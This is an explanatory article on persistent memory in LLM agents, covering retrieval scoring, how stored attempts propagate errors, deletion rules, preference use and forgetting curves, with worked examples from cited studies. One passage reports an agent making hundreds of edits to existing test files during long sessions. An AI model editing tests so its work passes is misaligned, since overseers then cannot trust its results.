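# Persistent memory in LLM agents: how stored items gain and lose influence on later behaviour

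## What is persistent memory in an AI agent, and how can a stored item affect later behaviour?

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent stores beyond a single session and can read back later. An agent consists of a large language model (LLM) and software that passes it tasks, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. The model keeps nothing between requests. It produces each answer or action from the text the software supplies for that request, called its context. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) therefore attributes every apparent act of remembering to the engineering around the model.

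Persistent memory can be simple to build. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a folder of notes for each project and loads the index file at the start of every session, up to its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Larger systems store their notes in a database and search it. In both designs, the memory consists of separate stored items, and an item can affect the agent's behaviour only after its text, or something derived from it, is loaded back into the context.

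### The agent loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of work from 2022 to early 2026, writes the loop as two equations. One gives the agent's action at step *t*, the other the memory it carries into the next step:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U\big(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, such as a user's message or the output of a tool, and $M_t$ is everything in the store at time $t$. $R$ is the reading procedure, which takes the store and the input and returns a few items. $g_t$ is the agent's current goals. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the rule that turns all this into an action $a_t$. In practice the policy is usually an LLM with a prompt, and $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers learned in training. In the second line, $U$ is the updating procedure, $o_t$ is what the environment returns after the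 action, and $r_t$ is any signal of how well things went.

With fixed weights, $\theta$ is the same at every step. If an agent behaves differently in March and June despite having the same input and goals, the difference must come from $M_t$ or from randomness in how the model picks words.

In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) shopping tasks with six linked steps each. At every step, the software searched the memory system using the current question, put up to three retrieved records in the prompt with the question, and then stored the question and the model's answer in memory. The model never saw the earlier conversation, so anything it carried from one step to the next had to pass through memory. A second model graded each answer, but the software neither showed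 the grade to the first model nor stored it in memory, so $r_t$ in Du's notation was empty.

The update $U$ often involves a model too. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes the procedure in Mem0, a widely used open-source memory system. One model call extracts facts from a conversation. Another compares each new fact with the five most similar stored facts and chooses whether to add, update, delete or make no change.

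Du stresses that the two equations depend on each other, because actions determine what the software writes, and what it has written shapes later actions. In Du's example, an agent wrongly records that a certain call to a web service always fails, so it stops making the call and never collects the evidence that would correct the record.

### What a store holds

Stored items come in three broad kinds. Facts and preferences, such as a home city or a taste for aisle seats, describe the user or the world. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, including its actions, observations and result. An abstraction is a rule, summary or skill that a model infers from trajectories or other records. Du gives an example of one kind turning into another, in which a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the three events may become the single entry "user prefers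 DD/MM/YYYY". Much of the literature uses terms from psychology, calling records of events episodic memory, general facts semantic memory and reusable skills procedural memory.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, also distinguish memory that fits the agent to a person from memory that lets the agent reuse its own experience on new tasks. The same database can hold both, but they go wrong in different ways. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that a fact is evidence for the model to weigh, a preference works as a standing instruction, and a stored skill is something the agent can execute. A mistaken fact may therefore do no harm, whereas an agent that uses a mistaken skill carries out its errors.

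### How a system picks items

Most systems choose items by similarity of meaning. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls this the dominant approach in agent memory and names the assumption underneath it, that an item is relevant if its meaning resembles the query's. The software first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that another trained model assigns so that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. It then compares the query with each item by cosine similarity,

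$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert},$$

that is, the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval places the *k* highest-scoring items in the context and leaves out the rest.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, none with a clear label. Suppose instead that an embedding had only three, standing for travel, money and food, and that the store held four items about a user. One comes from a remark the user made in March while asking about phone contracts: "I'm trying to save money this year." In June the user wants a hotel.

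| Stored item | Embedding | Score for "Find me a hotel in Lisbon" (4, 3, 0) | Score for "Find me a cheap hotel in Lisbon" (3, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at a good-value hotel in Porto | (12, 5, 0) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Prefers window seats on trains | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Is trying to save money this year | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Is allergic to nuts | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With *k* = 2, the plain request retrieves the Porto hotel and the train seats but not the remark about money. If the request includes the word "cheap", the search does retrieve the remark. So in this example, similarity search finds the remark only after the user has mentioned cost, which is when it adds least. Du makes the general point that the immediate input is often a poor search query. For example, someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, even if its wording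 doesn't resemble the question.

A larger *k* would have caught the remark. In tests with simulated household robots, *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) reports that similarity search missed the needed memory 13.9% of the time when it retrieved three items and 3.5% when it retrieved five. But retrieving more items also puts more irrelevant text in the context. Other systems match keywords, or combine both kinds of result and have a model rerank them. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared the three methods on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten very long conversations, each spanning many sessions. Keyword matching gave 57.1% correct answers, cosine similarity 73.4% and the combination 77.2%, averaged over three ways of storing the conversations.

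### Survival, retrieval and uptake

For the remark about money to change the hotel search, it must survive in the store until June, the software must retrieve it, and the model must take it up, meaning that its presence in the context changes what the model does. Each step depends on the one before it, so a later step cannot make up for an earlier failure.

Juli Huang's *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) isolated the first filter with simple tests, each a stream of ten one-line facts followed by two questions. The store had room for five facts, and the software could show three. When the store kept the five most recent facts, it still held the needed fact for 46.8% of the questions. Good similarity search found the fact in all of those cases. A selector with access to the right answer did no better, because neither method could retrieve a fact the store no longer held. Recall was zero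 for facts followed by six or more others. The experiment also shows how easily a comparison of memory systems can mislead. A system that kept every fact and searched by query scored 68.7 percentage points higher than one that kept five facts and showed the latest three. Better search accounted for only 15.5 of those points, and keeping every fact accounted for the other 53.2.

Huang then had a small language model answer 300 of the questions. The needed fact was absent for 158 of them, and for another 38 it was present but the model still answered wrong. The first number is high mostly because the store was half the size of the stream. Many real stores have room to spare and lose information by rewriting it instead. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) traced individual facts from raw conversations into the items that memory systems made from them. One system, Memory-R2, kept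 72.6% of the sampled facts intact, damaged about a fifth, and had no item for 6.6%. A summary of the March conversation that reads "user compared phone contracts" would lose the remark about saving in this way.

Rewriting can also make a fact harder to find without destroying it. He and colleagues found cases where the evidence was scattered over several items, mixed with unrelated material in one item, or reworded so that it matched the question less well. The resulting loss of accuracy shows up on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's long chat history, including some about facts that have changed and some with no answer in the record. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the answering model, two rounds of plain search over the raw history scored 90.0%. Eleven purpose-built memory systems scored between 63% and 84%.

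Uptake is the hardest of the three to observe. The direct test is to put the same question to the same model with and without the retrieved items. When Yuan and colleagues did this, the items in their best configuration improved the answer to 79.0% of questions and left it unchanged for 6.6%. Waseem and colleagues used a looser indicator, based on the model's own report of which records it used or, failing that, on word overlap between records and answer. By that measure, the system Acontext retrieved more records per shopping task than Mem0 (14.7 against 11.4), but the model used a much smaller share of them (15% against 84%). Mem0 also helped more. The models completed 24% of steps without memory, 26% with Acontext and 32% with Mem0. Acontext's store started out with two built-in skill descriptions, which may explain part of the gap, and word overlap measures resemblance more than influence.

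Researchers disagree about which filter stops the most stored items. Yuan and colleagues attribute wrong answers on 11% to 46% of all questions to retrieval, depending on the configuration, and on only 4% to 8% to poor use of the retrieved items. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) report nearly the reverse in *MemTrace*. Of 300 test questions about users, 21 had evidence that a simple search could not reach, 220 had reachable evidence but were still answered wrongly, and 59 were answered correctly.

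Much of the conflict comes from the definitions. Long and colleagues count evidence as reached when the search finds the session that contains it, even if the decisive sentence never gets to the model in usable form. Yuan and colleagues would count many such cases as retrieval failures. When Long and colleagues gave the evidence directly to the answering model, it answered 80% to 84% of the failed questions correctly. This suggests that models mostly use evidence they can plainly see, and that many of the failures MemTrace labels as poor use occur before the model starts reading. But models still have some trouble using evidence. Questions about how a fact had changed over time, which require the model to put several items in order, were the hardest for nearly every system.

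Suppose the saving remark does reach the model in June, next to a request for somewhere special for an anniversary. The model may offer cheaper hotels, ignore the remark, or apply it too strictly on the one occasion when the user meant to splurge. If the context held a past trajectory instead of a remark, the model might also simply copy it. After the booking, the software writes a new item: "Booked a guesthouse in Lisbon for 60 euros a night." The next time the user wants a hotel, that record will probably score higher than the original remark. Even if the remark were then deleted from the store, it would still influence the model through the booking record.

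Retrieval pressure is a useful name for the middle of this chain. It describes how strongly a system's scoring rules push an item back into the context, relative to competing items, but it has no unit or standard measure. In the table above, the remark about money is under less pressure than the item about train seats until the word "cheap" reverses the order. Many systems add other terms to the score, such as how recent an item is, how important a model judged it, or a utility learned from the results of earlier tasks. Because the pressure is relative, an old item can lose it without changing when newer and closer matches arrive. The pressure can also be too high. Ding and colleagues warn that a months-old summary may override fresh evidence "because it retrieves more strongly".

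### Environments that test action

LoCoMo and LongMemEval ask for answers. Four other environments make an agent do things, so that memory can change a course of action:

- *ALFWorld* (2020) is a text-based simulation of household tasks, such as putting a pillow on an armchair, to take the example in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026).
- *WebShop* (2022) is a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that fits a written instruction.
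- ScienceWorld is a text-based world in which the agent carries out school-level science experiments.
- AppWorld gives the agent a set of simulated apps and people, and its actions change the state of the apps.

The difference matters when interpreting results. Du notes that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo scored 40% to 60% on MemoryArena, the collection of linked tasks from which Waseem and colleagues took their shopping problems.

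### Research on keeping and on giving up

If the user later asks the agent to forget the remark about money, deleting one entry still leaves the summaries that included it and the guesthouse booking. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting state by the operations each one deals with. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieval, 200 with writing, 66 with forgetting, and 27 with rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad record. None of the works reported how often recovery from a corrupted record succeeded or what resources it took.

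A work can count under several headings, and Ding and colleagues describe the figures as scoping estimates rather than a census. But they aimed most of their searches at deletion, rollback and related topics, so their choice of searches is unlikely to explain the imbalance. The figure for rollback may even overstate the attention it receives, because it combines restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished workflow and reversing something already done in the world, such as a payment. The share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that the neglect is sensible because an agent can overwrite a wrong preference. They accept this for disposable state but reject it for permissions, lasting preferences and learned procedures, which continue to shape actions long after the session that produced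 them.

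## How closely does an agent follow the memories it retrieves?

Agents sometimes copy a retrieved memory almost exactly and sometimes show no sign of using it. An agent tends to produce almost the same output as a retrieved example of a similar task, including the example's mistakes, but it often ignores a retrieved fact about its user.

### Following a past attempt

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied the copying end of this range by running three agents through long series of tasks. EHRAgent writes code that answers clinicians' questions from electronic health records. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds. The CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and names the type of attack. Nearly all the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

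Each stored item pairs a past task with the agent's output for it. For each new task, the software retrieves the pairs with the most similar past tasks (four for EHRAgent, one for AgentDriver and three for the CIC-IoT Agent). Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembles the retrieved one, the more closely the new output resembles the stored output. They named this pattern experience-following.

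The three agents produce very different things, so each needed its own pair of measures:

| Agent | Similarity of the two tasks | Similarity of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Cosine similarity between embeddings of the questions | Score from a program that detects plagiarised code |
| AgentDriver | A score that falls exponentially with the distance between two descriptions of the car's state, goal and recent path | A score that falls with the distance between two planned paths |
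| CIC-IoT Agent | Average relative difference across the traffic measurements | Similarity between embeddings of the answers |

For the planned paths, $v_1$ and $v_2$, the score is

$$s = \exp\big(-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2\big).$$

Identical paths score 1, paths a distance of 1 apart score 0.37, and paths a distance of 2 apart score 0.02. In their appendix, Xiong and colleagues describe the second path in the comparison as the correct one, which would make the score a measure of accuracy. This may be a slip, because their definition of experience-following requires the second path to be the retrieved one.

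They then plotted running averages of the two scores over the series of tasks. Both averages stayed low when AgentDriver's store was fixed. When the store grew, the software found closer matches, and the outputs grew more alike along with the tasks. The other two agents showed similar patterns.

This correlation alone doesn't establish copying. Similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory and solved every task correctly would produce a similar plot. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the store's contents.

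### What happens when the store fills with mistakes

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding items. The fixed rule adds nothing to the starting store of 100 or 180 examples. The add-all rule keeps every attempt. Under the coarse rule, a language model judges whether the attempt was good enough to keep, although for EHRAgent the only test was whether the agent itself had declared the task finished. The strict rule, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, keeps an attempt only if it matches the known answer or, for driving, if the planned path stays within a set distance of the correct one.

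The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of stored items in brackets.

| Rule | EHRAgent (2,392 tasks) | AgentDriver (2,000 tasks) | CIC-IoT Agent (1,200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Add all | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Coarse | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Strict | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

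For health records and driving, an agent that kept everything (add-all) did worse than one that learned nothing. Accuracy stayed flat or fell under add-all as the series went on, but kept rising under the strict rule. The network results are much weaker evidence. With 1,200 tasks, chance alone could easily produce the differences among the first three rules, and the strict rule leads by only about three points.

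The health records results also show that a store can help even when many of its items are wrong. Under the coarse rule, EHRAgent answered about 750 questions correctly but added 1,781 attempts, so at least 1,000 of the added items held a wrong answer. It still scored nearly twice as high as with the fixed store. A program that gives the wrong answer may still use the right tables and syntax, and the coarse rule probably also removed attempts that had failed outright.

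To isolate the effect of bad outputs, Xiong and colleagues ran a variant on AgentDriver. For each task, the software retrieved the same past situations as before but replaced the agent's stored path with the correct one, so only the content of the examples differed. Performance in the ordinary and corrected runs diverged immediately, and under the add-all and coarse rules the gap widened as the series continued.

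They call this widening error propagation. The agent copies a flawed path from a retrieved item, the software stores the new flawed path, and the agent retrieves that one in a later task. An error can also return through a lesson that a model writes from the failed attempt. The strict rule also started behind its corrected variant, but it caught up and slightly overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks. So an agent's own good-enough paths can work at least as well as perfect ones.

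In another test, they added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's starting store and prevented it from adding new items. Performance fell quickly within the first 500 tasks. Errors could not pass from one new attempt to the next, so the drop came directly from the model's use of bad examples. Together with the corrected variant, this test is good evidence that stored outputs cause new ones to resemble them, at least in driving. They report neither test for the other two agents.

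Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the work with the larger GPT-4o and with DeepSeek-V3, again only on the driving agent. They compared the fixed store against the strict rule, with and without deletion, and found the same trends. Those models also date from 2024, and the comparison leaves out the add-all rule, so it gives little evidence of how readily a stronger model would reject a bad example.

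### Deleting items by use and by results

If bad examples do harm, removing them later should help. Xiong and colleagues tested two grounds for deletion, separately and in combination.

Deletion by frequency removes items that the software has seldom retrieved of late. Let $f_t$ be the number of times it has retrieved an item by now, and $f_{t'}$ the number at an earlier checkpoint. The item goes if

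$$f_t - f_{t'} \le \alpha.$$

For EHRAgent, the checkpoints were 200 tasks apart and $\alpha$ was 0, so an item had to be retrieved at least once in that period to stay. For the other two agents, the checkpoints were 300 tasks apart and $\alpha$ was 1.

Deletion by past usefulness looks at how the agent did on the tasks for which the software retrieved the item. If $\Phi_m$ is the score on the *m*-th such task, the item goes when

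$$\frac{1}{f_t}\sum_{m=1}^{f_t} \Phi_m \le \beta,$$

provided it has had about five retrievals, so that one unlucky task can't condemn it. With strict grading, EHRAgent's threshold $\beta$ was 0.7. An item that accompanied ten answers, six of them right, would average 0.6 and be gone.

The next table shows the results, with final store sizes in brackets. In each run, the same grader decided what to add and what to delete by usefulness.

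| Grader and deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, none | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Strict, by frequency | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Strict, by usefulness | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Strict, combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Coarse, none | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Coarse, by frequency | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
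| Coarse, by usefulness | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Coarse, combined | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |

Deletion by frequency shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, so most of what these agents had stored was apparently redundant. Deletion by usefulness raised accuracy for all three agents when the grading was strict, but with the coarse grader it lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy by more than seven points. A poor grader lets bad items into the store and later causes good ones to be deleted.

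Xiong and colleagues write the combined rule as the product of the two conditions, which would delete only items that fail both. But the combined rule left smaller stores than either rule alone, so the software must have deleted items that failed either condition.

Deletion still helped after the strict rule had kept out wrong attempts, and EHRAgent's results suggest why. The deleted items had matched later questions about as well as the surviving ones, but the code the agent wrote after retrieving them was much less like the stored code. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. A past question can closely resemble the new one and still need different code, so the agent has to rely on its own reasoning instead of following the memory.

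Xiong, Lin and colleagues have changed how they describe the stored items that cause this problem. In 2025 they called them outdated or irrelevant. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2026), the version published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they described them as attempts that seem correct but have limited or even misleading value as examples. They now also stress that the grades on later tasks label the stored items without extra work. Both changes fit the deletion results, in which a correct answer to an old question was a poor guide to whether the item would help with a new one.

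In their 2025 experiments, Xiong and colleagues also tested sudden changes in the type of task. They sorted the tasks for EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three groups by similarity and presented one group after another. Accuracy generally stayed close to that in the original mixed order, and AgentDriver under strict addition did slightly better than in the mixed order. For EHRAgent, deletion by usefulness alone did worse than the combined rule. A plausible reason is that an item that was useful for the old tasks keeps its high average after the tasks change, whereas a frequency rule drops it soon after retrievals stop. This is a mild test, because only the order of the questions changed and the right answers stayed the same.

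A last variant capped EHRAgent's store at its starting size of 100 items. After each task, the software deleted little-used items and then, if the store was still too large, the item with the lowest average usefulness. The agent did far better than with its original 100 items. Because the store was no larger, these gains came largely from which examples it kept.

### Recalling a preference without acting on it

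Unlike all of these stored items, a preference does not have the form of a finished answer. If a user once mentioned a pollen allergy and now wants ideas for a spring picnic, the model has to notice that the allergy matters and work out what to change.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested the two abilities separately on the same preference. Their Know test asks outright, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" Their Act test makes a request, such as a place and packing list for a picnic, without mentioning the allergy. The utilization rate is the share of preferences that passed the Act test among those that passed the Know test:

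$$\text{utilization rate} = \frac{\text{passed both tests}}{\text{passed the Know test}}.$$

They used 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users and wrote each preference into a conversation in three ways. In the explicit version, the user states it as the main point. In the incidental version, the user mentions it while asking for something else, such as help polishing an email. In the inferential version, the user never states it but gives enough clues to deduce it. About three unrelated conversations surrounded each relevant one. Without the history, the models passed fewer than 3% of the Know tests, so they could rarely pass by guessing.

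Of the 16 systems, four put the whole history into the context. GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of the explicit preferences but acted on only 37.9% of those. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. Retrieval can't explain these failures, since the relevant text was already in the context. Averaged over the three versions, the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled.

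The other 12 systems selected or reorganised the history before giving it to GPT-4o-mini. With the full history in its context, that model had a utilization rate of 16.3%. With Mem0's short extracted facts instead, the rate rose to 54.6%. The same model was thus much more likely to act on a memory when it arrived as a short statement than when it lay somewhere in some 30,000 tokens of conversation. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

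Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original conversation containing the preference. If the response now passed, they called it a retrieval failure. If it still failed, they gave the model the preference in one plain sentence. If the response then passed, they called it a comprehension failure, because the model had been unable to extract the preference from the conversation. If it failed again, they called it an application failure.

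| How the user revealed the preference | Recalled | Acted on, of those recalled | Failures from retrieval | Failures from comprehension | Failures from application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 97.7% | 72% | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Incidental | 30.9% | 46% | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Inferential | 52.3% | 46% | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |

The last column contains only about 117 of the roughly 1,800 cases in which Mem0 had recalled the preference. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, yet it rarely ignored a preference stated in a plain sentence. This agrees with Long and colleagues' finding that models mostly use evidence that is plainly present in their context. Much of the gap between having information and acting on it arises before the model has a plainly stated preference to follow. A request for a picnic may not retrieve the allergy, and an email about sneezing can't affect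 the model's behaviour until the model interprets it.

The Act test is also harsher than its name suggests. A judge, GPT-5, compared each response with one from the same model without memory, and passed it only if it seemed better fitted to the preference. The system therefore failed whenever the response without memory already suited the user. The test is too lenient in another way, because it doesn't penalise applying a preference where it doesn't belong. Hiding which response came from the system with memory changed 5% of a sample of verdicts, in equal numbers each way, so bias towards memory is unlikely to explain the results.

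Feng and colleagues emphasise health, where ignoring a memory could do the most harm. Mem0 acted on 44.8% of the health preferences it recalled, against 58.4% of neutral ones such as a liking for quiet mornings with tea. GPT-4o showed a wider gap, with 15.5% against 34.4%. The two newest models acted on recalled health preferences more often than neutral ones, with 61.8% against 51.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash and 71.3% against 57.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The particular weakness with health information may therefore be limited to older models, although more than a quarter of the health preferences Claude recalled still had no visible effect.

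### What carries over during a long run of work

Newer models still copy unchecked assumptions from earlier work. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro ordinary test tasks, either each in a fresh session or up to 40 in a row in one session. Some tasks involved a simulated phone with email, contacts and a calendar, and others involved fixing software bugs. The long sessions carried over the conversation and any files the agent had written, so they tested earlier context in general, not only a searchable memory store.

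Reusing a saved script is an extreme form of following memory, because running the script repeats every choice in it. In one session, an agent wrote a script that collected the user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk and was reused in later tasks, along with its hidden assumption that nobody has more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs, tasks succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked for completeness. This comparison is observational, and the two kinds of script may have been used for tasks of different difficulty.

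On the software tasks, all three models inspected 24% to 32% fewer files than in fresh sessions and began editing sooner. This mostly saved work for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose average accuracy stayed within a point of its usual level. DeepSeek v4 Pro's average accuracy fell by more than five points. It also made 542 edits to existing test files, which check whether code works, compared with 56 when it did the tasks separately.

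The carried-over text seems to cause the drop in effort. On the phone tasks, the drop appeared by the second task, long before the context was full. On the software tasks, the system replaced old conversation with a summary whenever space ran short, and DeepSeek's output then rose from 29% to 46% of its fresh-session level for the next two tasks. When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context to hold far more of the raw history, all three models did 4.3 to 15.1 points worse than in fresh sessions.

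They also showed that training can change the influence of earlier work. They trained another model, Muse Glimmer-30B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. One version practised phone tasks separately. Another, trained with a method they call Seq-RL, practised on the same data but started from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and did six more tasks. Its reward for each task depended partly on how well it did on later ones. Only about a quarter of the tasks in the saved sessions had succeeded, so the context contained many mistakes the model could copy.

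Neither version had trained on the software tasks. The version that had practised separately scored 21.9 points lower when it did them in one long session than in fresh sessions, while the Seq-RL version scored 6.0 points lower. The Seq-RL version still wrote only about half as much as it did in fresh sessions, so earlier work still reduced how much it had to write. The two versions differed most clearly in how often they checked their work. The Seq-RL version ran tests 2.7 times per task, and the other ran them about 1.1 times. The Seq-RL version also made more progress in all four areas of MemoryArena than before the training. How strongly an agent follows its past is therefore partly learned, and retraining the model can change a memory system's effects even if the system's rules stay the same.

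### When following is strong and when it is weak

An agent follows a retrieved item most closely when the item comes from a closely matching task and already has the form of the output the agent needs. The agent can then reuse a path, a piece of code or a whole script with few changes. The item's correctness has much less effect on how closely the agent follows it, which is why the storage rules mattered so much to EHRAgent and AgentDriver.

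An agent follows a retrieved memory least closely when it must first interpret the memory and then work out how it applies to a request that doesn't mention it. This is harder when the memory is surrounded by a long history, and easier when it is short and plainly stated. Newer models are better at acting on preferences, but they can still inherit an assumption without checking it, as the contacts script shows.

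None of these experiments gave a model the same information once as a preference and once as a worked example, so the effect of form is inferred from different tasks and models. If the effect is real, the record of a guesthouse at 60 euros a night should influence the next hotel search more than the old remark about saving money, even when both are in the context. The booking gives the model a result to imitate, including a price that may have suited only that trip.

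## Do memories grow stronger with use and fade without it?

Stored items grow stronger or weaker only if the memory system has a rule for it, because text in a database stays the same until a program changes it. Many systems favour items they have retrieved recently or often. Xiong and colleagues' frequency rule did this by deleting little-used items, but most designs only lower their rank. The simplest rules consider only time and the number of retrievals, not whether the agent succeeded.

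### Recency, importance and relevance

The best-known scoring rule comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They built a simulated village in which a language model ran each character from a long list of dated memories. Whenever a character had to decide what to do, the software scored every memory:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\,\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\,\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\,\text{relevance}$$

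Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when the software stores it. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory, so recency halves about every 138 game hours without retrieval. The software rescales each of the three so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then adds them with equal weights. It puts the highest-scoring memories into the context until the context is full.

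Under this rule, retrieving an item resets its recency to 1. Suppose the software stores two equally important and equally relevant memories at hour 0 and retrieves one of them at hour 150. At hour 200, that memory has a recency of $0.995^{50}$, or 0.78, and the other has $0.995^{200}$, or 0.37. If the other memory has the lowest recency in the store and a third is brand new, rescaling turns these values into 0.65 and 0. The earlier retrieval, perhaps for an unrelated reason, now gives the first memory an advantage equal to 65% of the full range of relevance.

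Rescaling also makes the steepness of the decay matter less than it seems to. If every item in a store had come up within the past two hours, the raw values would range only from 0.99 to 1, but rescaling would stretch them to span 0 to 1.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this score. Using it in a new setting requires new choices, such as how fast recency decays. If the village's decay rate were applied to real hours, the March remark about saving money would have a recency of about 0.00002 by June, assuming nothing had retrieved it in between. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the rule to coding agents and counts the agent's steps instead of hours. It gives recency a weight of 0.5, importance 2 and relevance 3, so recency can supply at most one eleventh of the maximum score, compared with one third in the village. An item's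 clock restarts only when the retrieval procedure selects it, not when the software includes it automatically. Otherwise an item could stay fresh just by being in every prompt.

### A forgetting curve that flattens with each recall

In the village, the effect of a retrieval wears off at the same rate however many came before it. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave each recall a lasting effect as well. Their system for companion chatbots computes an item's retention as

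$$R = e^{-t/S},$$

where $t$ is the time since the item was stored or last recalled and $S$ is its strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to $S$ and sets $t$ back to 0. The lower $R$ falls, the more likely the system is to forget the item.

Suppose $t$ counts days and the system stores two items, A and B, on day 0. It recalls A on days 1, 2 and 3, and never recalls B.

| Day | Strength of A | Retention of A | Retention of B |
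|---|---|---|---|
| 1, just before the recall | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2, just before the recall | 2 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 3, just before the recall | 3 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.0003 |

On day 8, five days have passed since A's last recall, so its retention is $e^{-5/4}$, or about 0.29. B's is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. Raising the strength matters more here than restarting the clock. If recalls had only restarted the clock, A's retention would be $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. If they had only raised the strength, it would be $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

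Zhong and colleagues call the model "exploratory and highly simplified". For example, three recalls in one conversation raise a memory's strength as much as three recalls spread over three weeks. The model therefore leaves out the spacing effect, the benefit people get from spreading practice out, even though Zhong and colleagues list it among their inspirations. They include forgetting because it can make a companion seem more natural, which is a different aim from answering more questions correctly.

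The village's rule and MemoryBank's both renew a memory when it is retrieved, whether or not the model uses it. In Waseem and colleagues' shopping tests, the model used only about 15% of the records that Acontext retrieved. Either rule would have renewed the unused records too.

### What designers borrow from research on human memory

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and tested himself later. He forgot much of the material within hours and the rest more slowly, a pattern now called the forgetting curve. *FadeMem* (2026) still builds on that curve. Later experiments showed that people who practise recalling something usually remember it longer than people who spend the same time rereading it, which is known as the testing effect.

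Recall can also weaken memories. In 1994, Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork showed that practising some members of a category makes the unpractised members harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. Someone who practises "orange" as a fruit may find "banana" harder to recall. Researchers also describe reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it temporarily open to change. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux found that blocking protein production in part of a rat's brain just after the rat recalled a fear memory weakened that memory later. *AI Meets Brain* describes recall as starting a period in which the brain can update, strengthen or weaken the memory.

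These findings explain why designers chose certain rules, but only tests on agents can show whether the rules help. People who benefit from testing have to produce the answer themselves, and a database lookup involves no comparable effort. Stored text also doesn't decay. A fading rule might still help, for example because old items are more often out of date or because a smaller store is easier to search.

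### Designs in which retrieval changes the store

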